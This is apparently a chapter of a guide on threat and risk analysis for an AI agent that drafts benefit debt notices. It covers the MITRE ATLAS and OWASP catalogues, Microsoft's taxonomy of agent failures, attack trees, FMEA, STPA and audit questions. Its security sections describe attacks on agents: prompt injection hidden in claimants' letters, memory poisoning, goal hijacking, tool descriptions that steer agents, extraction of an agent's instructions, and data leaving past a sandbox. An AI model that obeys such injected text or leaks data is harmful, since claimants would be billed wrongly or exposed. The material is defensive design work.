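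MITRE ATLAS grew out of a 2020 project by Microsoft, the US research organisation MITRE and 11 others. It sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* identifies two tactics that ordinary security models lack. One covers preparation, such as training a copy of a model to practise on. The other concerns how much access the attacker has to the model, which the office can decide when it designs the system. Claimants need no direct access to the scoring model, while its own engineers have full access.

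ATLAS changes quickly. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics and about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques, an increase of about half in eight months. EC-Council, a training company, gives the same total of 170 and also counts 57 case studies, up from 33, and 35 mitigations, up from 26. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes monthly releases and has added much more on agents. The register should therefore record which release the team used. Users can also filter techniques by strength of evidence. A technique marked "feasible", for example, has worked in a research setting, which is a reason to record it but perhaps not to delay a launch.

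The shortest catalogues come from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Its 2025 list for language-model applications has ten entries. Van hamme and colleagues give them as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, the supply chain, data poisoning, improper handling of outputs, leaks of the system prompt, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which software stores text for searching), misinformation, unbounded consumption and excessive agency. Excessive agency means that an agent has more power than its task needs, such as one with a caseworker's database account. OWASP issued a separate top ten for agents in December 2025, after consulting more than 100 experts. These were the current editions in March 2026, and a team should check for newer ones before it starts.

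None of these catalogues shows which attacks matter in an office's own system. Van hamme and colleagues criticise the OWASP and NIST guidance for describing classes of problem without tracing them through a particular workflow. The benefits office has to do that tracing itself. For each catalogue entry, it should name the flow or process where the attack could happen, or write down the assumption that rules it out.

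### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

The most informative catalogue for agents is Microsoft's, because the company revised it after a year of trying to break real systems. The first version came out in April 2025. According to Microsoft, its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, began with failures it had found in Microsoft's agents. Researchers, security staff and product teams across the company then vetted the list, and the team interviewed outside practitioners to refine it. The catalogue separated security failures from safety failures, which harm users or society, and separated failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse.

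The second version followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as largely forward-looking and the second as based on 12 months of attacks on agents already in use. The technology had also changed. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, appeared in January 2026, and an audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities in it. In 2025, researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

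The revision added seven categories. The right-hand column applies each to the benefits office.

| New category | What goes wrong | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component from another company carries written instructions that change the agent's behaviour, with no malicious code | A document-reading tool comes with a description that steers the agent away from some files |
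| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal | The agent treats closing the case as its task and stops checking the debt |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | One agent claims an identity or permission it lacks, and another accepts the claim | Not possible with one agent, but possible if the office adds a second for appeals |
| Computer-use visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for an agent that works through the screen | Relevant if the agent operates an old case system through its windows and buttons |
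| Session context contamination | Material from an early step biases later ones, though no single step looks wrong | A claimant's first letter slants how the agent reads every later document |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the connection between agent and tools, for instance so that one tool overrides another | The tool for employers' records changes how the agent uses the claims database |
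| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when a person must approve | A notice repeats the agent's internal instructions to the claimant |

The year of testing confirmed several of the original concerns. Prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable attack. The testers also often poisoned an agent's memory, so that one successful injection affected later sessions. This is a good reason to start the case notes at F8 empty for each claim.

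The testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. The office should therefore not count the caseworker's approval as a safeguard in the register until someone has tested it against deliberately corrupted drafts. Microsoft recommends that the approval screen show what the software will do, based on the underlying commands rather than the agent's description. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse. In the benefits office, a deduction from next month's benefit would need more scrutiny than a request for another payslip.

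The tests also revealed problems the team had not expected. Contamination within a session worked well and was hard to detect, because most systems had no way to examine the session as a whole. Disclosure of an agent's inner workings is mostly an embarrassment in a simple chatbot, but here it enabled many of the most damaging attacks, and testers could often get the information just by asking. Microsoft's announcement also says the findings falsified some of the 2025 predictions but does not name them, so a team cannot use it to drop any category.

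The announcement describes frequencies only as "high" or "very high", without counts, and covers only the systems that one company's team chose to attack. It is good evidence that the failures happen in working products, but it gives the benefits office little basis for estimating how often to expect them.

### Attack trees and their arithmetic

Checklists and catalogues produce single threats, but an attack often requires several steps to succeed. An attack tree shows how those steps combine. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into steps until each is small enough to judge. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others are all necessary. Van hamme and colleagues cite a 1999 article by the security writer Bruce Schneier for the technique.

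Suppose somebody with a grudge against a claimant wants the office to send that claimant a false debt notice. The attacker first has to corrupt the agent's draft, and can do this with a hidden instruction in a letter, which succeeds with probability 0.3, or with a forged payslip, which succeeds with probability 0.1. A caseworker then has to approve the draft, which happens with probability 0.5. These figures are all invented.

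If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. Multiplying by the chance of approval gives 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.185.

MATRA uses the easiest-path rule, which avoids multiplication. The analyst takes the highest value among alternative methods, since an attacker will prefer the easiest, and the lowest value among steps that must all succeed, since the hardest step limits the attack. Here the analyst takes 0.3 from the alternatives 0.3 and 0.1, then compares it with 0.5 and keeps the lower value, 0.3.

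The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about how the steps are related. The easiest-path rule gives the true probability if the steps succeed together, so that the payslip works only when the letter would have worked too, and the caseworker approves every draft the attacker has corrupted. Independence means that the success of one step doesn't change the probability that the next will succeed. Real attacks usually fall between these two cases.

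The rule looks cautious here because it gives a higher answer, but its answer can also be far too low. The two changes to the example in the table show this.

| Situation (invented figures) | Independence | Easiest-path rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods at 0.3 and 0.1, approval at 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.3 |
| The same methods, but better checks cut approval to 0.4 | 0.148 | 0.3 |
| Ten methods at 0.1 each, approval at 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.1 |

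In the second row, the office has improved its caseworkers' checks, but the rule shows no benefit because approval was not the hardest step. A manager who relied on the rule might cancel a useful control. In the third row, many unlikely methods together make an attack likely, but the rule counts only one of them. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, so they also look at all the feasible paths together.

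Multiplication can also give the wrong answer if the 0.5 is the rate at which caseworkers approve drafts with ordinary mistakes. It has to be their approval rate for corrupted drafts, which may be higher because an attacker designs a false draft to look convincing. If caseworkers approved 90 per cent of corrupted drafts, the result would be 0.37 × 0.9 = 0.333, higher than the easiest-path answer. The register also has to state how many attempts the probability covers. An attacker who can upload one letter can usually upload five, and a chance of 0.185 for each attempt becomes 0.64 over five independent attempts.

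The easiest-path rule suits an early session in which people can say only "low", "moderate" or "high", because these words cannot sensibly be multiplied. Once the office has test results, it should calculate with those numbers under different assumptions about how the steps are related. If the assumption changes which control looks best, the next test should measure how the steps are related, for example by giving caseworkers a set of corrupted drafts and counting how many they approve.

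### A leak that sandboxing did not stop

MATRA's case study shows how an attack tree can change a design. Van hamme and colleagues modelled a developer who runs a small online booking business and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent can run commands on the developer's computer, query the customer database, and read and answer customers' emails. The analysts started with the harms the business most feared and worked back to the ways each could happen. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 3, then multiplied them to get a risk score of up to 9.

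In the main example, a malicious customer with little technical skill tries to obtain other customers' personal data. For the attack to succeed, an email must take control of the agent's behaviour, and the data must then leave the system. The analysts judged both steps highly likely in the default configuration and the impact high, which gave a risk of 9.

The analysts next considered a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps the agent's commands off the network. The risk stayed at 9 because the tools that send emails and chat messages ran outside the sandbox, so data could still leave in an outgoing message. The risk fell to 3 only when the analysts added a list of approved email recipients and a filter on links that might carry data out. The likelihood that an email could take control of the agent never changed, because the agent still had to read customers' emails.

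MITRE (2026) studied the same product from the attacker's side, mapping the attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and looking for chokepoints, the techniques attackers depend on. Both analyses suggest spending less effort on spotting every bad message and more on the step the attacks share.

The location of that step depends on the harm. In another of MATRA's scenarios, a competitor gets the agent to run a database query so large that the booking site stops working. The sandbox doesn't help here either, because the agent needs the database to do its job. Limits on the database itself, such as a maximum running time for each query, reduced the risk from 9 to 3. The method also rates accidents, including harmful actions by an agent that nobody has attacked.

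The scores are expert judgements about a design, and nobody checked them by attacking a running system. They are also only ranks, so a fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that two-thirds of the risk has gone. The analysts rated the impact of eight of their nine scenarios "high", so the impact scale barely distinguishes them. More seriously for a public office, MATRA measures impact on the business. An analyst who followed it literally would rate a leak of claimants' data by the city's fines and damaged reputation, and might never consider the danger to a claimant whose violent former partner learns their new address. The benefits office should rate harm to claimants as well as harm to the city.

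With that change, the office could use the same tree for its own agent. To prevent a leak, the software could send each notice only to the address on the claim and remove any links from the text. These limits would do little to prevent a false debt, because the notice would go to the right person through the approved channel. To prevent that, the office has to control how the sum enters the notice. Ordinary software could calculate the debt from checked wage records and insert the figure, leaving the agent to write only the explanation. A hidden instruction could still distort the explanation, but it could not change the calculated debt.

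## Listing failures that need no attacker

Software that calculates a debt from wage records can reject every forged letter and still bill the wrong person if an employer's report was filed under someone with the same name. No attacker is involved, so the team needs another way to find this kind of failure. Two methods from safety engineering suit the benefits office. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the work step by step, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works back from the harm to the decisions that could lead to it.

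### FMEA, one step at a time

The analyst lists the steps and writes down the function of each, meaning what it has to achieve. The list should cover the whole job, not just the software. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, point out that bad outcomes in a clinic often come from the workflow rather than a technical fault. They advise hospitals to map the whole process first and choose the level of detail carefully. The benefits office's data-flow diagram already shows seven processes, but "approval" is too coarse for this purpose. The caseworker has to open the documents, compare the sums, check the address and reject a doubtful draft. Each of these steps can go wrong separately, so each needs its own line.

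The next column is for the failure mode. Without prompts, people tend to write "it crashes" and move on. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sorts failure modes into types that work well as prompts: the function does not happen, it happens only in part, it goes too far, or something unintended happens instead.

The analyst then follows the effect as far as the affected person and looks for the cause. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* has a useful list of causes, including tools that time out or change their data format, unclear rules about whom to alert, and weak control over changes to the system. An agent can also fail in planning or in carrying out an action. The last column, the means of detection, records how somebody would notice the failure, preferably before it reaches a claimant.

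Here are four rows for the benefits office, with invented figures.

| Step and function | Failure mode | Effect on the claimant | Cause | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: file each wage report under the right person | Unintended result: the report goes into someone else's file | A claimant receives a demand based on a stranger's wages | The software matches on name and date of birth, and two people share both | The caseworker compares the employer's name with the one on the claim form |
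| Scoring: score every claim each month | Partial: the run stops after 60,000 of the 100,000 claims | An overpayment continues for another month, so the eventual debt is larger | The run reaches its time limit | The software compares the number of scores with the number of claims |
| Approval: compare the draft with the documents | Does not happen: the caseworker approves without comparing them | Any mistake in the draft reaches the claimant | Earlier drafts were nearly always right, so the caseworker has stopped looking | A supervisor adds a few drafts with known mistakes and counts how many come back |
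| Collection: deduct at most a tenth of the monthly benefit | Goes too far: the software deducts a tenth for each of two debts | The claimant cannot pay the rent | The software applies the limit to each debt separately | A monthly report adds up all the deductions for each claimant |

The last column often shows the team what to build. A simple count catches the unfinished scoring run on the day it happens. The misfiled wage report is harder to catch because the only check is a caseworker noticing an unfamiliar employer, and the third row describes caseworkers who no longer look. The office would do better to prevent the mistake by asking employers for a reference number unique to each person.

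Many teams then score each row for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, which ranks the failures already listed but doesn't identify new ones.

FMEA starts with small failures and works up to their consequences. Mercolli and colleagues pair it with a fault tree, in which the analyst starts with a bad outcome and works down to the failures that could produce it. The tree looks like an attack tree without the attacker. It is useful when the team already knows which outcome it fears most, but it adds little if nobody has thought of that outcome.

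### STPA, from losses to unsafe decisions

The first of STPA's four steps is to list losses and hazards. A loss can be of anything the people involved value, including privacy and fair treatment as well as life and property. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt the method to AI in a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They suggest listing four to six losses and no more than ten. The benefits office might choose these: a claimant loses a home or goes without food, a claimant loses money that is rightly theirs, a claimant's private details reach a stranger, and the city loses money it could fairly recover.

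The team then writes down the hazards that could lead to those losses. PHASE recommends starting with two to six, and three will do for this example:

- **H1:** The city is collecting debts that claimants do not owe.
- **H2:** The city is taking money from a claimant who has not had a fair hearing.
- **H3:** A claimant owes the city money without knowing it.

Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, a rule the system must obey. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) pairs a rule against the hazard with a rule for what to do if it happens anyway. In its example, the safeguards on an AI model must always match what the model can do. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For H1, the first rule would be that the city must not collect debts that claimants do not owe. The second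 would be that if it does, the office must find out, stop collecting and refund the money. The second rule is harder to satisfy because the team has to explain how the office would find out.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can direct or restrain whom, whereas a data-flow diagram shows where data goes. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It takes control actions and receives feedback about the results. Thomas (2024) adds that every controller bases its actions on a process model, which is its picture of the current situation, and that this picture can be wrong.

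| Controller | Control action | What it acts on | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of benefits | Sets the rules and the daily workload | Caseworkers | Monthly totals of notices and appeals |
| Caseworker | Approves a notice, which sends it | Collection software | None once the notice has gone |
| Collection software | Deducts money | The claimant's benefit | Payments, and orders from appeals |
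| Appeals officer | Suspends or cancels a debt | Collection software | The claimant's objection and evidence |

The gap in the second row was easy to miss in the data-flow diagram. Appeal outcomes go to the investigation records but not to the caseworkers, so a caseworker could approve wrong notices for years without learning that any were wrong.

PHASE advises keeping the first drawing this small, with three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions. The next version should include the training of the scoring model, which analysts often leave out. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. Only two covered the system's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues argue that the root cause of a model's mistake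 may lie in its data or training, where an analyst who studies only the running system will not find it.

### Four ways to get a debt notice wrong

The third step is to work out when each control action would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because the controller does not take it, takes it when it should not, does it incorrectly, takes it at the wrong time, lets it last too long, or stops it too soon. The table applies these cases to the debt notice. Sending a letter takes only a moment, so the last two rows concern the demand for payment, which can stay in force for months.

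| Way of going wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The caseworker sends no notice while the city is still overpaying the claimant | H3 |
| Given wrongly | The caseworker sends a notice to a claimant who owes nothing | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The caseworker sends a notice to an old address, and deductions begin before the claimant hears of it | H2 |
| Too early | The caseworker sends a notice before the employer has confirmed a disputed wage report | H1 |
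| Too late | The caseworker sends a notice three years later, when the claimant no longer has the payslips to dispute it | H2 |
| Too long | The collection software keeps the demand in force after the claimant has repaid the debt | H1 |
| Too short | The collection software closes the demand after one instalment, and the claimant thinks the debt is settled | H3 |

An office worried about wrongful demands can easily forget the first row. Cancelling every doubtful notice would remove H1, but some claimants would then run up debts they could never repay.

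A full entry names the controller, the action, how the action goes wrong, the context and the hazard. The context matters most because an action such as sending a notice is usually right. An engineer can work out what the approval screen has to show from "The caseworker sends a notice when the wages on file belong to another person", but not from "The caseworker sends a wrong notice".

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take the unsafe action. Beginners get stuck at this step, according to *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), which proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. PHASE has a shorter set of prompts, which cover how the controller decides, its picture of the situation, and the feedback it receives. Analysts usually find two to five scenarios for each unsafe action.

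A caseworker may send a notice based on a stranger's wages for several reasons. The office may have told caseworkers to approve any draft without a visible mistake, which is a bad rule for deciding. The screen may show the total wages but not the employer, so the caseworker has a false picture of the claim. Similarly, in Thomas's teaching example, a spacecraft's computer shuts off a thruster in the air because its process model wrongly places the craft on the ground. The caseworker may also have made the same mistake last month and never heard about the appeal.

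PHASE adds scenarios that traditional STPA does not usually cover, in which the system changes faster than its safeguards. For example, the supplier might update the agent's language model and make the drafts more fluent. Caseworkers who used to spot bad drafts by their clumsy wording might then approve them, even though the approval process has not changed.

### When every part works as specified

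The timing prompt also uncovers a hazard that arises even when every part works as designed. In an invented example, a claimant has 28 days from the date of the notice to object. Appeals officers then have 14 days to register the objection, and an order to suspend the debt goes out when they do. The collection software makes its first deduction on day 29 unless it has received that order. Each period looks reasonable by itself, but a claimant who objects on time can still have money deducted before the objection is registered.

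A claimant objects on day 27, within the deadline. The software takes the first deduction on day 29, as its specification requires. An appeals officer registers the objection on day 38, three days inside the limit, and the order goes out that afternoon. By then, the city has held the claimant's money for nine days without anyone reading the objection. This is H2, and it breaks the office's rule that no deduction begins while an objection is open. The same thing could happen to anyone who objects after day 15.

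An analyst filling in an FMEA table would ask what happens if appeals takes longer than 14 days, or if collection deducts before day 29. Neither happened here. A good analyst might still notice the clash, but nothing in the table prompts them to compare the two rows. In STPA, the analyst has to consider whether the suspension order could arrive too late, which means comparing its timing with that of the deduction. The office could fix the problem by having the software suspend the debt as soon as an objection arrives, before anybody reads it, or by moving the first deduction to day 43.

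The control structure also shows how a claimant can win an appeal and then be flagged again for the same error. Suppose a claimant proves that an employer reported the wrong wages, and the appeals officer cancels the debt. The officer's decision goes to collection and to the investigation records, but no flow in the diagram takes it to the claims database. Next month the scoring model reads the same wages and flags the same claim. The agent drafts a new notice, and the caseworker opens the documents and finds that they support it, because the claimant's new evidence went only to appeals. This second notice requires no new mistake by anyone. The appeals officer needs a way to correct the wage record as well as cancel the debt.

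### What each method finds and costs

The best-known direct comparison is a small study by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven, which wrote safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault trees once, each time on a different system.

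| Method | Average share of requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3 per cent | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6 per cent | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1 per cent | 88 minutes |

STPA's share was 12 percentage points higher than FMEA's, or about a third larger, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe as 12 per cent more effective. STPA also took 22 minutes longer, about a quarter more time. Both differences were statistically significant. The students found the methods about equally easy to use and to understand.

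Each method's averages come from only three reports, one from each group, so one unusually able or quick group could change them considerably. The students also had little experience of safety analysis. Each task had a two-hour limit, and the STPA groups used nearly all of it, so the experiment may understate both how long STPA takes and how much it finds.

The measure is also weaker than the name Abdulkhaleq and Wagner give it, recall, suggests. Recall normally means the share of all the real problems that were found. Here the total was whatever the groups wrote down, so a requirement that everybody missed did not lower anyone's score. The three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that the total counted a requirement twice if two methods both produced it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that beginners who use STPA write more requirements, but it does not show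 that those requirements matter more. None of the three systems makes decisions about people.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues compared the two methods in a setting closer to the benefits office, although theirs is one case and not an experiment. They applied both to a product that generates images from text, covering the preparation of its training data, its assembly from several models, and its use by a film-maker. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes in the three parts, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Each method produced 47 in total, so STPA did not find more than FMEA.

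With both methods, the analysts found that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA led them to problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. A benefits office could easily have the same problem if its engineers change the agent's instructions in February and its lawyers don't interpret a new income rule until March.

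The lead author ran all six analyses. Each took about 10 to 12 hours with either method, not counting the interviews and workshops that supplied the information. Someone who uses both methods will probably carry ideas from one to the other, which may hide differences between them.

Language models may reduce the cost of these analyses. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that they speed up the drafting of failure modes, causes and effects but score them inconsistently, so people still have to check the results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, rather than value, as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA, and presents a tool that runs the method with a language model. The project then applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included emailing a report that still contains errors and letting a doctored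 system description steer the analysis. An office that uses such a tool should have a caseworker review the output and remove any failures that could not happen there.

### What practitioners thought of the methods

A method that finds more failures is of little use if nobody has time for it. The best evidence on this comes from interviews that Rismani and colleagues held in 2022 with 30 machine-learning practitioners: eleven researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and only two engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the practitioner for ten.

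The practitioners liked the structure because their own work on social risks was often improvised. Several found FMEA similar to exercises they already did. The practitioners also liked that STPA starts from people and what they could lose, and that it includes the people around the model. Some worried that an FMEA analyst could fill in the whole table without considering who would use the system or where.

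They also had trouble with particular steps. In FMEA, they could divide a product into functions but not the model inside it, since a large model has no clear internal parts. They were unsure whether the "effect" column should list harm to the company or to the public. In STPA, they did not know where to stop drawing the control structure. The interviews were too short for them to give proper feedback on loss scenarios, the step where beginners need the most help.

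Most of the practitioners' doubts were about their employers. Product teams earn credit for launching, and an analysis can delay a launch. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person. STPA seemed the harder method to introduce because it was less familiar and needed cooperation between more teams. The practitioners wanted evidence that it worked before investing in it.

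These were first impressions from people without safety training, most of them at large technology companies. They show why a team might resist the methods, but not how well it would use them after a month of practice. A public office has different incentives from a technology company, although a launch date set by a minister can have much the same effect as one set by a product manager.

Rismani and colleagues also warn that neither method can settle whether a technology should exist. A team could use both to make gender-guessing software slightly safer without ever asking whether anyone should build it. Similarly, the benefits office could fix every failure listed in its tables and still have to explain to the public why it scores claimants at all.

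### Three cases behind PHASE

PHASE came out of three attempts to use STPA on real AI projects, and each ran into a different difficulty.

A Dutch hospital was developing a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon had to decide whether the doctor or the alarm was in control, and they drew a diagram for each case. If doctors may ignore the alarm, the doctor is the controller and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alarm constrains the doctor and moves to the top of the diagram. The benefits office also has to decide who controls whom. If caseworkers must justify every rejected draft but no approved ones, the agent has more control over the notices than the organisation chart shows.

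In the second case, Canadian researchers were working on software that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, with no human approving each dose. The analysis of the device identified 17 unsafe control actions, all involving too much or too little insulin. None directly raised a social or ethical concern. Those concerns appeared only in a separate analysis of how the researchers designed the software, which included a scenario where the training environment left out some groups of patients. An analyst who examines only the running device may therefore conclude that a system is fair just because the analysis left out the design stage, where unfairness can enter.

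The third case was the image generator that the researchers had also analysed with FMEA. People can use it for almost anything, so "use of the product" was too vague a boundary. They narrowed the analysis to a film-maker producing a video for a client. A benefits office that buys a general-purpose language model should likewise analyse a specific use, such as drafting debt notices, rather than the model in general.

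The cases show that people can apply STPA, with some adjustment, to quite different kinds of AI, but not that it prevents harm. The researchers compared STPA with another method, FMEA, only for the image generator. STPA produced no more entries than FMEA, though some were of a different kind. The lead author conducted the analyses and then wrote the guideline from them, although students later tested it. None of the three systems was an agent. PHASE also shares a limit of STPA, which describes every relationship as control and feedback. This suits a caseworker approving a draft better than two caseworkers persuading each other to make a bad decision.

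The guideline states that results depend heavily on the analyst and suggests having several people work separately and compare their lists. For the benefits office, a caseworker and an engineer would make a good pair.

### Choosing a method

The evidence is too thin to declare a winner, but the two methods suit different systems well enough for a team to choose sensibly.

| System | Where to start | Reason |
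|---|---|---|
| A fixed sequence of steps, such as filing wage reports | FMEA | The staff who do each step know how it goes wrong |
| A decision that several people or programs can start, stop or overrule | STPA | The worst problems may lie in timing and missing feedback |
| An agent that chooses its own steps | STPA, then FMEA on each tool it can use | Nobody can list all the steps beforehand, but the tools are known |
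| A general-purpose model with no settled use | Neither, until the team picks one use | Losses and functions depend on what people do with it |

A team with a simple system and one free afternoon should do an FMEA, because it can learn the method quickly and will get some usable rows. If an automated decision can make people lose money or their home, the extra time STPA takes is easy to justify.

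The benefits office needs both STPA and FMEA. It should apply STPA to notices, deductions and appeals before it signs the contract with the model's supplier. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues recommend starting STPA earlier than FMEA because the relations between parts are harder to change later than the parts are. Someone who understands how the whole office works should lead the STPA. The staff who run intake, drafting and approval can then do an FMEA of their own steps. At 10 to 12 hours for each analysis, the two would take one analyst about three working days, plus the time to gather information.

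The office should record the results in one register. The misfiled wage report in the FMEA table is a cause of the wrongful notice in the STPA table, so the office should link both to H1. Otherwise two managers may each assume that the other is fixing the problem.

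## Listing harms an auditor would look for

An auditor examines a system's rules and whether the operator can justify what happens to people when the system follows them, whereas an attacker looks for ways to make the system break them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) compares a system that harms people while following its rules to a power station that runs reliably while polluting its surroundings. An engineer who measured only the station's output would miss the pollution.

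*Data Patching* (2026) explains that an audit needs an object to examine and a standard to judge it by. In the benefits office, the object is the whole decision, from the claim to the deduction. The standard comes from benefits law, equality law and the office's published rules. An auditor would ask whether the decision is lawful, whether the model's target is a fair stand-in for what matters, who is affected by errors, whether a person can learn the reason for the decision and contest it, and whether the records are enough to prove what happened.

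### From questions to register entries

A benefits decision can be unlawful because of what went into it. Examples in the UK include bias that amounts to discrimination and reliance on an irrational consideration, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. The auditor must also consider whether the results justify scoring everybody. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which new claimants can get before their first payment of Universal Credit. The department's top official, Schofield (2025), reported in a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. Schofield credited the department's controls as a whole with preventing far more. But the department has no formal programme of random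 checks to measure what share of requests is fraudulent, which makes it hard to show that scoring every request is proportionate.

The target is the outcome a model learns to predict. Amsterdam built a model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and trained it on past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The benefits office's model also learns from past investigations, including their false labels. Even a correctly recorded overpayment may be the office's own mistake.

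In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its entry in a public record of government algorithms, DWP says it does not tell staff which referrals came from the model, and mixes in other cases for comparison. This discourages staff from simply trusting the model, but it also means they cannot tell a claimant why the department picked their request. Claimants can appeal against the payment decision but have no separate way to challenge the model. The benefits office could hide the score until the caseworker has decided, then add the reason for the flag to the notice.

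Access to evidence often decides whether a challenge succeeds. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) tabulates 30 benefits cases by how much access challengers had to the evidence. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an Idaho case about health benefits, the challengers had full access and succeeded. In Indiana, challengers to automated welfare decisions had no access and failed. But there are exceptions. California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits even though there was no such access.

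The table turns the questions into entries for the benefits office, with invented details.

| Question | Entry | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decision lawful? | The city may recover an overpayment only if the claimant could have noticed it, but nobody checks this before a notice goes out | The caseworker records why the claimant could have noticed |
| Is the target a fair stand-in? | The model predicts what investigators recorded, so it repeats their habits | The office investigates a random sample of claims each month, whatever their scores |
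| Is the target a fair stand-in? | The model looks only for overpayments, so people who receive too little stay underpaid | Caseworkers correct any underpayments they find in the same sample |
| Who bears the errors? | One group of claimants receives wrong flags more than twice as often as the rest | The office counts wrong flags by group and stops scoring if the gap passes a set limit |
| Can a person learn the reason? | The notice gives a sum but not the wages or dates behind it | Software adds the wage records and pay periods to every notice |
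| Can a person contest it? | A claimant who reads little English misses the 28-day deadline | The office translates notices and accepts objections by phone |
| Can the record prove what happened? | The supplier updates the language model, and the office cannot show how the agent produced an old draft | The office stores each draft with its documents, instructions and model version |

### Why most flags are wrong

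A model can look accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a month, of which 2 per cent are overpaid. Its model catches 90 per cent of the overpaid claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, so each month it flags 1,800 claims correctly and 4,900 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
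| Overpaid | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not overpaid | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags, or 27 per cent, are right. Overpayment is so rare that 5 per cent of the other claims outnumber 90 per cent of the overpaid ones. If 20 per cent of claims were overpaid, the same model would produce 18,000 right flags and 4,000 wrong ones, so 82 per cent would be right.

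Comparisons with chance can hide this. Picking claims at random would find an overpayment 2 per cent of the time, so the office could truthfully say its model was 13 times better than random selection even though nearly three-quarters of its flags were wrong. DWP describes its own model as about three times more effective than a random sample. An auditor cannot tell from that ratio alone how many honest claimants the model refers.

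Four caseworkers have to find the mistakes. Each works 150 hours a month, so together they have 36,000 minutes, or about five minutes per flag. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, they can do 1,800 a month, and the office would need 15 caseworkers to check every flag. The register should therefore list lack of time as a cause of careless approval, since more training would not fix it.

The totals are also inconsistent with a figure elsewhere in the register. When the team worked out how false labels build up in the training data, it assumed that 100 of the 2,000 notices the office sends each month were wrong. If each notice begins with a flag, at least 200 must be wrong, because only 1,800 flags are right.

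Flagging fewer claims would help. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 70 per cent of overpayments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other claims. The model would produce 1,400 correct flags and 980 wrong ones, so 59 per cent would be correct and each would get 15 minutes. The office would miss 600 overpayments a month instead of 200, and some of those claimants would run up larger debts without knowing it. Both effects belong in the register, so that whoever chooses the threshold can see the harms each option would cause.

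### Who receives the wrong flags

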